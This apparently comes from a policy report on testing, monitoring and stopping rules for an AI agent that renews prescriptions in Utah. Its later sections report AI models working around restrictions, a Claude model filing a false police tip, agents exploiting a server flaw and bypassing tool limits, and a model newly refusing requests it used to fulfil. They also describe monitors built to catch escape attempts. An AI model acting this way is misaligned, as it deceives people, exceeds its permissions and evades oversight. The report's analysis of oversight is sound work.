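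In adversarial testing, testers write dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur. They could, for example, write 300 realistic cases of patients on blood thinners who describe their bleeding vaguely. If the agent referred every case to a physician, the rule of three would put its failure rate on such cases below 1%. If one in 200 blood thinner requests is like this, fewer than one in 20,000 would go wrong in this way. The calculation assumes that the test cases vary as much as real ones, and it leaves out hazards that nobody thought of. Testers can also try to manipulate the agent, as outside testers did in Utah.

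Hard limits on an agent's actions are the most dependable protection, because they work even if the model behaves badly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs, and Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its list. Utah could also cap the number of blood thinner renewals per day, so that a shared fault would affect fewer patients before somebody noticed. After its own incident, AISI began requiring a specific justification for granting internet access. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. But no hard limit can stop an agent from renewing a permitted drug for the wrong patient.

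Incident reporting can reveal harms that the other methods miss. Medicines regulators depend on it because a drug trial with a few thousand participants will rarely detect a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Utah has part of such a system, since Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, pass on complaints, and tell users how to complain to the state directly. But reports alone can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many harms went unreported. Linking renewals to hospital and death records would help much more than adding another complaints line.

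### Safety cases and the Validity Case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The writer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For Utah, the overall claim might be that renewals without advance review cause serious harm less than once in 10,000 cases. Part of the case might look like this:

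| Smaller claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't supply controlled drugs | Hard stops | A retest of the weaknesses that outside testers found |
| It asks every question that matters | A fixed set of topics, including side effects and interactions | A check for gaps, since the state has already proposed adding questions about bleeding |
| It passes on patients who give worrying answers | Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | Tests on rare, dangerous cases |
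| Someone will notice if patients come to harm | Doctronic's duty to report | A link to hospital and death records |

Each gap is a reason to keep physicians checking renewals in advance. The table also shows where more data would help most. Another thousand ordinary renewals would add little evidence for any of the four claims.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a related document, the Validity Case, for institutions that use AI to make claims about people. The institution states the exact claim behind its decisions, explains what could undermine it and shows why the evidence applies to the people affected. The developer supplies evidence about the system's abilities and known limitations, while the deployer has to show that this evidence applies to its own workflow. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with its own consequence:

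| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution rewords or withdraws it |
| The claim makes sense but lacks evidence | It gets more evidence, narrows the use or holds off |
| The evidence supports a limited use | It permits only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim or a key assumption | It suspends the use, investigates and reconsiders past decisions |

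The claim that Utah's agent can safely renew prescriptions on its own would get the second finding today. The state could still run a trial, because the proposal lets regulators separately authorise controlled evaluations with safeguards.

The duty to reconsider past decisions is especially useful against shared faults. If physicians discover in month eight that the agent has been misreading one kind of answer, Doctronic should fix the fault and contact everyone who gave that answer. The proposal also requires the institution to say who can suspend the system and which changes trigger a new assessment. Utah's agreement lets either side end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't specify what evidence would oblige them to do so.

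### Cases written to fit a decision

One objection is that a company that has already decided to deploy an agent can write a persuasive argument for doing so. This has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

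Mukundan and colleagues anticipate some of this. They want institutions, where feasible, to set the standard of evidence before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the results. They ask for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives could undermine the review's credibility. They also warn that "a completed template alone provides no assurance", and say that the Validity Case itself needs testing.

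An independent assessor helps only if it does the work. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave also criticised. Utah could choose and pay the assessor itself, give it access to the full records, and pay a second team to argue that the agent is unsafe. It could also require Doctronic to state in advance what result would make it abandon each claim. For the claim about worrying answers, that result might be a single missed bleed in 300 test cases.

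These measures would make dishonesty or laziness in a safety case easier to expose, but a safety case would still be easier to manipulate than a well-run trial. Utah should therefore use trials for any harm common enough for them to detect, and rely on safety cases only for rarer harms. Even without a safety case, officials who end advance checks after 250 patients are assuming that the remaining risk is acceptable. If they had to state that assumption in writing and estimate the risk, the medical board could challenge it before the checks end.

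## Rules for stopping a trial or a rollout

A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end or pause a trial. If Utah ran the trial of 12,400 renewals described earlier, reviewers would start finding errors in the first week, and by the second month the agent might look clearly better or worse than the physicians. Somebody would then have to decide whether to continue. Without a stopping rule, a supplier can keep the trial going while the results look bad and stop once they happen to look good.

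### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the agent and the physicians are equally good. A single test at the 5% level, at the end of the trial, has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real. If the state tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With 10 tests it is 19%, and with 50 it is 32%. The statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Brian Rowe published these figures in 1969. If testing could continue forever, a significant result would be certain to appear eventually.

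The measured gap between two equally good arms drifts by chance. A single test at the end measures it once, while repeated tests give more chances to find a large gap. Five independent tests would have a 23% chance of a false alarm. The figure for repeated looks at one trial is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks.

### Boundaries for planned looks

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts extremely strict and then relaxes. For five equally spaced looks, the thresholds are as follows, where *z* is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error.

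| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 4.56 (p = 0.000005) |
| 2 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 3.23 (p = 0.0013) |
| 3 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.63 (p = 0.008) |
| 4 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.28 (p = 0.023) |
| 5 | z = 2.41 (p = 0.016) | z = 2.04 (p = 0.041) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a result of p = 0.03 at the final analysis doesn't count as significant. To keep 80% power, the trial also has to be about 23% larger if it runs to the end, or roughly 7,600 renewals per arm instead of 6,200. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary adds only about 3% to the trial's size, and its final threshold is close to the ordinary 5%, so it suits a trial that should normally run to the end.

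Both methods assume that the state fixes the number and timing of the looks beforehand, which is awkward if a reviewer falls ill or the board wants an extra meeting. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 by treating the 5% as a budget. The plan sets what share of the budget the trial may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. In the simplest plan, the two shares are equal. A look at 30% of the data can use 1.5 percentage points, and an unplanned look at 40% can use another 0.5, which leaves 3 for later. Statisticians then calculate the threshold for each look from the amount available for it. The board can change its timetable, but it must not add a look because of the latest results.

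### Stopping for benefit

Stopping a trial early for benefit lets everyone have the better service sooner, but it tends to exaggerate how much better the service is. Suppose the agent's true advantage is exactly the size the trial was designed to detect with 80% power. The trial can then stop at the first look only if the observed advantage is at least 1.7 times the true one under Pocock's boundary, or at least 3.6 times under O'Brien and Fleming's. A trial that stops at that point has therefore overestimated the advantage by chance, even though the agent really is better.

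*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions and had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if the completed trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have shown a cut of about 43% (0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57). For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together did not show a significant benefit. The exaggeration was greatest in trials that stopped with fewer than 500 events.

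The comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat. Trials with lucky results were more likely to stop early, which left the unlucky ones among the completed trials, so those may underestimate the effect. But stopping early clearly biases results upward. A supplier whose trial stopped early will quote the early figure in its sales material, and a buyer should assume that it is too high.

Stopping early also makes it harder to detect harms that are rare or slow to appear. Utah has little reason to hurry, because physicians can renew the same prescriptions in the meantime. The state could rule out stopping for benefit before, say, half the planned renewals are in, and use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary after that.

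### Stopping for futility

A trial is futile when it has little chance of reaching its goal. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better if the agent is as good as its designers hope. Halfway through, the two arms have identical results. Even if the designers are right, the chance of a significant result at the end has fallen to about 21%. If the second half goes like the first, the chance is well under 1%. Monitoring boards often consider stopping when this chance, called conditional power, drops below 10% or 20%.

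Stopping for futility can't produce a false claim of benefit, so it doesn't use up any of the 5% allowed for that error. The risk is abandoning an agent that would have turned out to work. In a non-inferiority trial, identical results at halfway are a good sign, and the trial is futile only if the agent is so far behind that it is unlikely to finish within the margin.

### Whether harm should need less evidence

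O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is a poor choice for stopping a trial because of harm. At the first look, each arm of the Utah trial would have about 1,240 renewals. If the physicians had made 12 serious errors by then, this boundary would stop the trial only if the agent had made at least 47. The threshold would be 27 with Pocock's boundary and 24 with an ordinary 5% test.

The main argument for requiring less evidence to stop is that wrongly continuing does more harm than wrongly stopping. If the agent really is worse, more patients are injured each week it stays in use, and they agreed to take part on the understanding that somebody was watching. If it isn't, stopping mostly sends people back to the physicians they have now. A lower bar also fits the burden of proof, which is on Doctronic to show that the agent is safe, not on the state to show that it is dangerous.

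But a low bar for stopping produces many false alarms. The outcome set proposed earlier lists six specific harms. If these were unrelated, and the state tested each at the 5% level at all five looks, an agent no worse than physicians would have about a one in three chance of setting off at least one alarm. A false alarm harms patients who have no other way to get their medicine. Ending a trial on weak evidence also leaves it unclear whether the agent is harmful, so the supplier can call the result a fluke and sell the agent to another state. CAST, the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, ended its tests of two drugs early on evidence strong enough that doctors largely stopped using them.

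Most of this disagreement goes away if the state separates pausing a trial from ending it. A week-long pause causes little disruption, so modest evidence of harm should be enough to trigger one while independent physicians check whether the errors are real. To end the trial and declare the agent harmful, the state should need evidence about as strong as it would need to declare the agent beneficial.

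### A score that stays valid after every case

Five checks over several months are too few to protect patients from an agent that performs badly at the start. The state could instead use a monitoring score, which reviewers update after every case and may check at any time. The score comes from a test that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War for inspecting munitions.

Suppose a serious error rate of 1% is acceptable, because physicians have the same rate, and the state wants to catch an agent with a rate of 3%. The score starts at 1. Each case multiplies it by how much more likely that result is at 3% than at 1%:

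- A serious error multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
- A clean case multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98.

The reviewers pause the agent when the score reaches 20. Here is how that might go.

| Case | Result | Errors so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Clean | 0 | 0.80 |
| 12 | Error | 1 | 2.4 |
| 31 | Error | 2 | 5.0 |
| 47 | Error | 3 | 11.1 |
| 59 | Clean | 3 | 8.7 |
| 60 | Error | 4 | 26.1 |

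Four errors in 60 cases give a score of 3⁴ × 0.98⁵⁶ ≈ 26, so the agent pauses at case 60. The timing of the errors affects earlier scores but not the score at case 60.

The chance of a false stop is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the reviewers check. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the average effect of one case on the score is:

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. Imagine 1,000 such gamblers, each of whom leaves on reaching £20. They start with £1,000 in total, and a fair game doesn't change that on average, so on average no more than 50 of them can leave with £20. Peeking doesn't help them, because no strategy for choosing when to leave can make a fair game profitable. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. If the true rate is below 1%, the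 game is worse than fair and false stops are rarer still. In this example the actual chance of a false stop is about 3.5%, below the 5% limit, because the score usually jumps past 20 rather than landing on it.

The rule quickly stops an agent that is much worse than physicians. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is 3%, the rule stops it after about 260 cases on average, by which time it has made about eight such errors. At 2%, stopping it takes roughly 1,700 cases. At 1.5%, the score tends to shrink and the rule will usually never stop the agent, even though the Utah trial is supposed to reject that rate. The state could run a second score that tests 1% against 1.5% and use the average of the two. An average of fair games is also fair, so the limit of 20 still works, but the rule becomes slower to catch the worst agents. The score is best used as an alarm during the trial, not as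 a replacement for the comparison at the end.

The score also reacts slowly when errors become more common after a long good run. After 1,000 cases at a 1% error rate, it will typically have fallen to about 0.0001. If a software update then raised the rate to 3%, the score would need about 700 cases just to return to 1. Reviewers should therefore reset it to 1 after every update, accepting another 1 in 20 chance of a false stop each time. The guarantee also assumes that the chance of an error in each case stays at or below 1%, regardless of what happened in earlier cases. A shared fault breaks this assumption by producing errors in clusters, but a cluster of serious errors is a good reason to pause anyway.

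### Gates for a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, each stage gives the agent more users or less checking. Utah's current plan moves to the next stage after 250 patients and again after another 1,000, subject to benchmarks that have no passing scores. A patient count measures how much data there is, not whether the data are good. The gates below use the numbers from earlier sections, and the state could reasonably choose stricter ones.

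| Stage | Checking | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance approval | A physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | No more than 10 serious errors in 1,000 proposed renewals, and physicians catch at least nine in ten errors that the state has planted |
| 2. Trial | The agent acts alone in one arm, and reviewers check every renewal within a day | The agent passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of half a percentage point |
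| 3. Limited service | Chance still decides who gets the agent, and reviewers check a random 10% within a day | A year of hospital records on 14,100 patients per arm rules out a rise of one point in admissions and deaths |
| 4. General service | Random checks continue | – |

Ten errors in 1,000 would put the 95% upper limit on the agent's error rate at about 1.8%. That is probably low enough to begin a closely watched trial, but it is too high for general use. Independent physicians with the full medical record would have to count the errors, since the approving physicians may simply follow the agent.

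If a gate's condition isn't met, the agent stays where it is. Three further rules cover what happens when something goes wrong.

| Response | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Pause | The score reaches 20, an unexpected cluster of harm appears, or the reviewers' results stop arriving for two days |
| Return to the previous stage | The investigation confirms the problem, or fails to explain it within 14 days |
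| Immediate stop | The agent renews a controlled drug, changes a dose, or uses an account or system it has no permission to use |

A single event justifies an immediate stop when the agent's hard limits should have made it impossible. For example, one renewal of a controlled drug shows that a safeguard has failed. A death alone does not justify a stop, because some patients will die however well the agent works. If 1% of these patients die each year from any cause, that is 62 deaths among 6,200 patients, and a rule that stopped at the first death would stop every trial. Each death should get a review within a day, and an immediate stop only if the agent broke one of its limits.

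Programs should enforce these stops, because instructions to the agent may not be enough. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes what Anthropic calls "persistence", its model Claude's habit of working around a restriction when it can't finish a task. An agent with that habit might also work around an instruction to stop. Utah could make a pause reliable by cutting the agent's connection to pharmacies. Blocking the forbidden action before it happens would be better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

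Somebody also has to do the agent's work during a pause. If clinics have stopped handling renewals because the agent does them, patients will run out of medicine, so officials will be reluctant to order a pause. The state should make Doctronic keep enough physicians on call to take over the requests, and should test this with a planned one-day pause before stage 3.

### Who decides

Large medical trials usually have an independent monitoring board of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board sees the results for each arm while the trial is running, but the sponsor and the trial's doctors normally don't. A sponsor that knew its product was falling behind might change the analysis, and doctors who knew might stop enrolling frail patients. The board recommends whether to continue the trial, but the sponsor generally makes the formal decision.

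InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a product that lets engineers compare versions of an agent on real traffic instead of relying only on fixed test sets. That is an improvement, and a vendor's dashboard can reveal a fault within minutes, while a monitoring board may meet every few months. But the people who read the dashboard also built the agent, chose what the dashboard measures and will have to explain any delay to their managers. They can also look as often as they like, so unless the software corrects for repeated looks, they will see many differences that are due to chance.

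Utah's arrangement is closer to the dashboard. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, both from Doctronic. The Office and Doctronic had also agreed to change what data the company would collect, and a stopping rule can't depend on data that the company may negotiate to stop collecting. The Office can require changes if it observes risks, so it already has the power to enforce a stopping rule.

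The state should appoint a board with a physician, a pharmacist, a statistician, an engineer and somebody who speaks for patients, none of them paid by Doctronic. It should have direct access to the renewal records, because a board that sees only the company's summaries is little better than a reader of its dashboard. The powers to stop and restart should be unequal:

- Programs enforce the immediate stops, with no meeting.
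- Doctronic, the reviewing physicians and the state can each pause the agent without asking anyone.
- Only the state can restart it or open the next stage, after the board has published its advice.

Under this rule, one nervous reviewer could halt a service that thousands of people use, and Doctronic could object to that. The board should therefore meet within two days of any pause.

### A rule works only as fast as people notice harm

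The monitoring score needs reviewers to spot each error soon after it happens. Suppose an agent with a 3% serious error rate handles 100 renewals a day and reviewers check them all, but their findings arrive late. The agent goes on working during the delay:

serious errors before the pause = 0.03 × (260 + 100 × days of delay)

| Delay | Serious errors before the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1 day | 11 |
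| 7 days | 29 |
| 72 days | 224 |

Checking only a sample has a similar effect. If reviewers check 10% of renewals, they need 2,600 renewals to reach 260 checked cases, and the agent makes about 78 serious errors before the pause even if they check each sampled case immediately.

A delay of 72 days is realistic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes what its models did on real websites during tests and internal work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got at data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

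In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, and submitted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the dates.

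| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the false tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it and shuts down the test process | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

(Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).)

Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip, so almost all the delay was in noticing it, and a faster decision would have made no difference. The police didn't notice the tip either, because a filter had marked it as spam and nobody read it. That was lucky, since a believable tip in a murder case could send detectives after an innocent person. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

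Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been reviewing old transcripts since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones until last. That order was reasonable, but the false tip was in one of the "lower-risk" tests. Novaknown also relays press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, 19 of them in August, while the tip was still unread. Finding the tip sooner might not have prevented the applications, since they may have come from a different test. The delay can also be longer, as with the fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, which dated from January 2026 but which Anthropic did not find until August.

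The events that stop an agent at once should be ones a program can detect. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but left it free to submit forms. A program can detect a form submission, but a person has to judge whether one is destructive. Utah's list should likewise say "renews a drug that is not on the list" rather than "acts unsafely".

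Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. This is a good condition for a restart, because it tests the company's ability to notice a problem as well as the model's tendency to cause one. But it sets no numerical threshold, and Anthropic itself will decide when it is met. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new tools blocked all the cases in the report when the company tested them, but the engineers knew about those cases when they built the tools. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it underlined the need for independent verification.

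An outside tester could estimate how often the monitoring misses violations by planting 60 new ones without telling the company what they are. If the monitoring caught all 60, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 5%, at least for the kinds of violations the tester thought of. Utah could likewise plant prescription errors and record how many hours pass before somebody reports each one. The state could then use that delay to calculate how many renewals a day it can safely allow. If an agent makes serious errors in 3% of renewals, reports take three days, and the state will accept no more than ten serious errors in that time, the limit is about 110 renewals a day (10 / (0.03 × 3)).

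## Whether a result holds for new versions and new settings

Even if Utah completed its planned trial, it would have tested only one version of the agent, on patients in one state. Police forces across the United States once had to decide how far to trust a similarly narrow result. In 1981 and 1982, officers in Minneapolis responded to minor domestic assaults according to a randomly ordered pad of coloured report forms. The colour of the top form determined whether the officer arrested the suspect, sent him away for eight hours or gave the couple advice. Sherman and Berk (1984) reported in *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* how many suspects in the 314 cases were violent again within six months.

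| Police response | Repeat violence in police records | Repeat violence in victim interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 19% | 37% |
| Sent away | 24% | 33% |

Arrest did best on both measures, although the interview figures come from only 161 victims.

The share of 117 big-city police departments that preferred arrest for minor domestic assaults rose from 10% in 1984 to 43% two years later. *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, by Sherman and Cohn, describes how Sherman sought publicity, timing the final results for a holiday weekend with little competing news. Lawsuits and campaigners also pushed departments towards arrest, but about a third of departments said the experiment had influenced them. *Mandatory Arrest for Domestic Violence* (Miller and Kelley, 2022) reports that 23 states required arrest by 2019.

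Sherman and Berk had advised against laws requiring arrest for domestic assault. They thought police should probably arrest in most cases, but warned that arrest might make some suspects behave worse and that their trial was too small to tell.

### Five more cities

The federal government then paid for replications in five other cities, and the published results conflicted. The National Institute of Justice (2001) published a combined analysis of 4,032 incidents that used the same definitions for every city. In interviews, victims reported further aggression by about 36% of suspects assigned to arrest and 48% of those not assigned to arrest. Police records showed a much smaller benefit, which was not statistically significant.

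Miller and Kelley relied mainly on police records and found no average effect across the six trials. On their scale, where a negative number means less violence, the result for Minneapolis was −0.56, while the results for Omaha, Dade County, Colorado Springs and Charlotte were between −0.06 and 0.11. The Minneapolis trial, which came first, probably overestimated the benefit.

Arrest seemed to deter suspects who had jobs, but in some cities it seemed to make unemployed suspects more violent. Twenty-three years later, 9.3% of the Milwaukee victims whose partners had been assigned to be arrested had died, compared with 5.7% of those whose partners had received a warning. Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, and the researchers had not predicted the difference in death rates, so it needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

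It is still unclear whether arrest reduces repeat domestic violence. *Outcomes Associated with Arrest for Domestic Violence* (Connor, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent reduction, and the result depended partly on what arrest was compared with. But *Deterrence or Backlash?*, a quasi-experimental study from England, estimated that an arrest cut repeat calls to the police by 51% over the following year.

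The Minneapolis trial was good evidence that arrest reduced repeat violence there over six months, compared with two alternatives. It could not show that arrest would work in a city that released suspects within an hour, because Minneapolis kept most arrested suspects in jail overnight. It also did not test whether a specially trained crisis team would have done better. Researchers kept contacting victims throughout the six months, and this attention may have deterred some suspects.

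The legal scholar Richard Lempert argued that police should have waited for replications before changing policy, as doctors would with a new cancer drug. Sherman and Cohn replied that existing police practice had almost no evidence behind it, and that regulators sometimes approved drugs after one large trial. Their reply is a fair defence of a police chief who adopts a policy that can be changed back, but a poor one of mandatory-arrest laws, which are harder to reverse. Sherman and Cohn acknowledge that these laws also made replication impossible in the states that passed them. An organisation that gives every case to an AI agent after one successful trial likewise loses the comparison group it would need to repeat the trial.

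### What has to be the same elsewhere

Deaton and Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that a trial's result applies to the people in it, and that applying it elsewhere requires further reasons. A cause usually works only alongside other conditions, which they call support factors. For example, a television left on can burn a house down only if there are other conditions, such as faulty wiring and something to catch fire.

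The average effect therefore depends on how common the support factors are. In the replications, 87% of suspects in Colorado Springs had jobs, compared with 47% in Milwaukee. Suppose, with invented effects, that arrest lowers repeat violence by 10 percentage points among employed suspects and raises it by 10 among unemployed ones. The average effects would be:

Colorado Springs: 0.87 × (−10) + 0.13 × 10 = −7.4 points

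Milwaukee: 0.47 × (−10) + 0.53 × 10 = +0.6 points

Even if both cities ran perfect trials, one would find a large benefit and the other would find none. But employment alone can't explain the real results. About 60% of the Minneapolis suspects were unemployed, yet Minneapolis reported the largest benefit. Deaton and Cartwright's advice is hard to follow because it is easy to think of a plausible support factor and be wrong about it.

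Another approach is to repeat the trial in many places and compare the results. The National Institute of Justice analysis found no significant difference between its five cities in how well arrest worked. Deaton and Cartwright discuss payments to parents who send their children to school. All but four of 29 estimates from various countries were positive, though they ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. Deaton and Cartwright accept that this result applies fairly well in other places, because most countries have parents who want money and schools within reach.

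A systematic review can turn such variation into a forecast. Suppose trials at many hospitals show that a booking agent reduces missed appointments by three percentage points on average, and the true effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of two points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of similar hospitals would see a change in missed appointments between a seven-point fall and a one-point rise. About 7% would see some rise. A hospital manager can use this forecast without knowing why the agent works, provided the hospital resembles those in the trials.

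Deaton and Cartwright's objection to relying on repetition comes from Bertrand Russell. A chicken learns to expect the farmer to feed her every morning, and she is right until Christmas, when he wrings her neck. More mornings would not have helped, because she didn't know why he was feeding her. A hospital with 50 good trials of one model is in a similar position when the supplier replaces that model.

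### Five doublings in one trial

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. If Utah recruited patients for six months and followed each of them for twelve, the trial would last 18 months. At that pace, the task length would double five times during the trial, to 32 times its starting value.

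The state would be deciding about a very different model from the one it had tested, though not necessarily one that is 32 times better at renewing prescriptions. The agent may already have been close to the physicians' level, and an update can improve a model overall while making it worse at noticing one drug interaction. Models changing during a trial is a common problem. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) reports that planned AI trials in an economics registry last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models.

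METR's research shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, and in February 2026 estimated that programmers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster. Neither figure was statistically significant, but METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had in early 2025.

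The follow-up probably understated that help, because some programmers refused to join a trial that required them to do some work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Paying people more might bring some of them back, but as AI becomes part of ordinary work, a group without it stops being a realistic comparison. Utah should therefore record which AI tools the physicians in its control arm use.

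*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems from interviews with 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One interviewee's model started refusing requests it had previously carried out, although its name had not changed. Others worried that people in the control group would secretly use AI, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model overnight, but a new trial needs new participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the companies' internal trials may face different problems.

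Paskov and colleagues point out that if only some participants in the AI group get a new version, participants in that group no longer receive the same treatment. If everyone in the group gets it at once, the comparison can remain fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a service that changed during the study.

### Keeping the evidence current

Utah could use that distinction to run two tests. The test of serious errors described earlier needs 6,200 renewals per arm. At 100 renewals a day in each arm, that takes about two months, so each major version could have its own test, with updates frozen until it ends. The test of hospital admissions and deaths takes more than a year, so it should cover the service as a whole, including its updates. The state could then tell whether patients do better when the agent is used and regularly updated, but it couldn't credit the result to any one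 version.

A trial with replaceable arms would make this easier. RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, compared several drugs with usual care, dropped those that failed and added new ones without starting again. Utah could keep a permanent group of patients whose renewals physicians handle, add an arm for each new version and close the arm for the old one. It should compare each version only with the physician group's results from the same months, in case winter or a drug shortage changes the results. Some patients would always have to wait for a physician, though, even if the agent proved better.

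The Center for Global Development proposes a third arm that tests the service as people would run it at scale, perhaps with a cheaper model or a less expert supervisor. In Utah, physicians in one arm could review renewals at the pace of a busy clinic. The Center also wants researchers to publish early results and failed pilots in a shared register, along with the model they used. It calls for trials whose results hold across models but concedes that nobody has yet established how to design them.

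Fast trials are possible when the outcome appears quickly. The Center cites one in Sierra Leone that tested an AI tutor on more than 1,700 mathematics students in eight weeks.

Cheaper tests can provide evidence between trials. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends starting with a full impact evaluation, then using A/B tests and surrogate outcomes as the product changes, and repeating the full evaluation once enough has changed. This makes sense if the organisation can withdraw an update when the next full evaluation goes badly. If the agent makes irreversible decisions, such as whose home to repossess, the organisation needs the evidence before it deploys the update.

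Utah's cheapest bridging test would be to run the new version on requests from the last trial. Reviewers have already judged the old version's decisions, so they need to look only at cases where the two versions disagree. If that happens in 3% of the 6,200 requests, they have 186 cases to review, or about 31 hours' work at ten minutes each. Suppose the new version corrects 25 serious errors and introduces 15 new ones:

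change in error rate = (15 − 25) / 6,200 = −0.16 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.36 points to a rise of 0.04. Testing both versions on identical requests gives a more precise estimate than testing them on separate groups of 6,200 patients.

An important weakness of the replay is that patients were answering the old version's questions. If the new version asks about bleeding less clearly, the old transcripts won't show it. Physicians should therefore also approve a sample of the new version's live renewals in advance. Because a bridging test is a surrogate, the state should check at each new trial whether the replay predicted the result. If the replay predicted an improvement and the trial found more errors, the state should stop relying on the replay.

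### Which changes need new evidence

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for predictable changes, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new machine. It is harder to write a plan for a new language model whose abilities nobody knows yet. The plan also can't strengthen the original evidence, which seldom includes a randomised trial.

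The European Union's AI Act instead sets a general threshold. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects whether it complies with the law, or a change in its intended purpose. That leaves room for argument about most updates. Utah could avoid much of the argument by listing the changes beforehand:

| Change | Evidence needed before general use |
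|---|---|
| Reworded instructions, same model | A replay of past requests, plus test cases written to be dangerous |
| New model, same drugs and powers | The same checks, then 1,000 live renewals with advance approval and a new trial of serious errors |
| New class of drug, or permission to change doses | A full new trial, because the old one did not cover the task |
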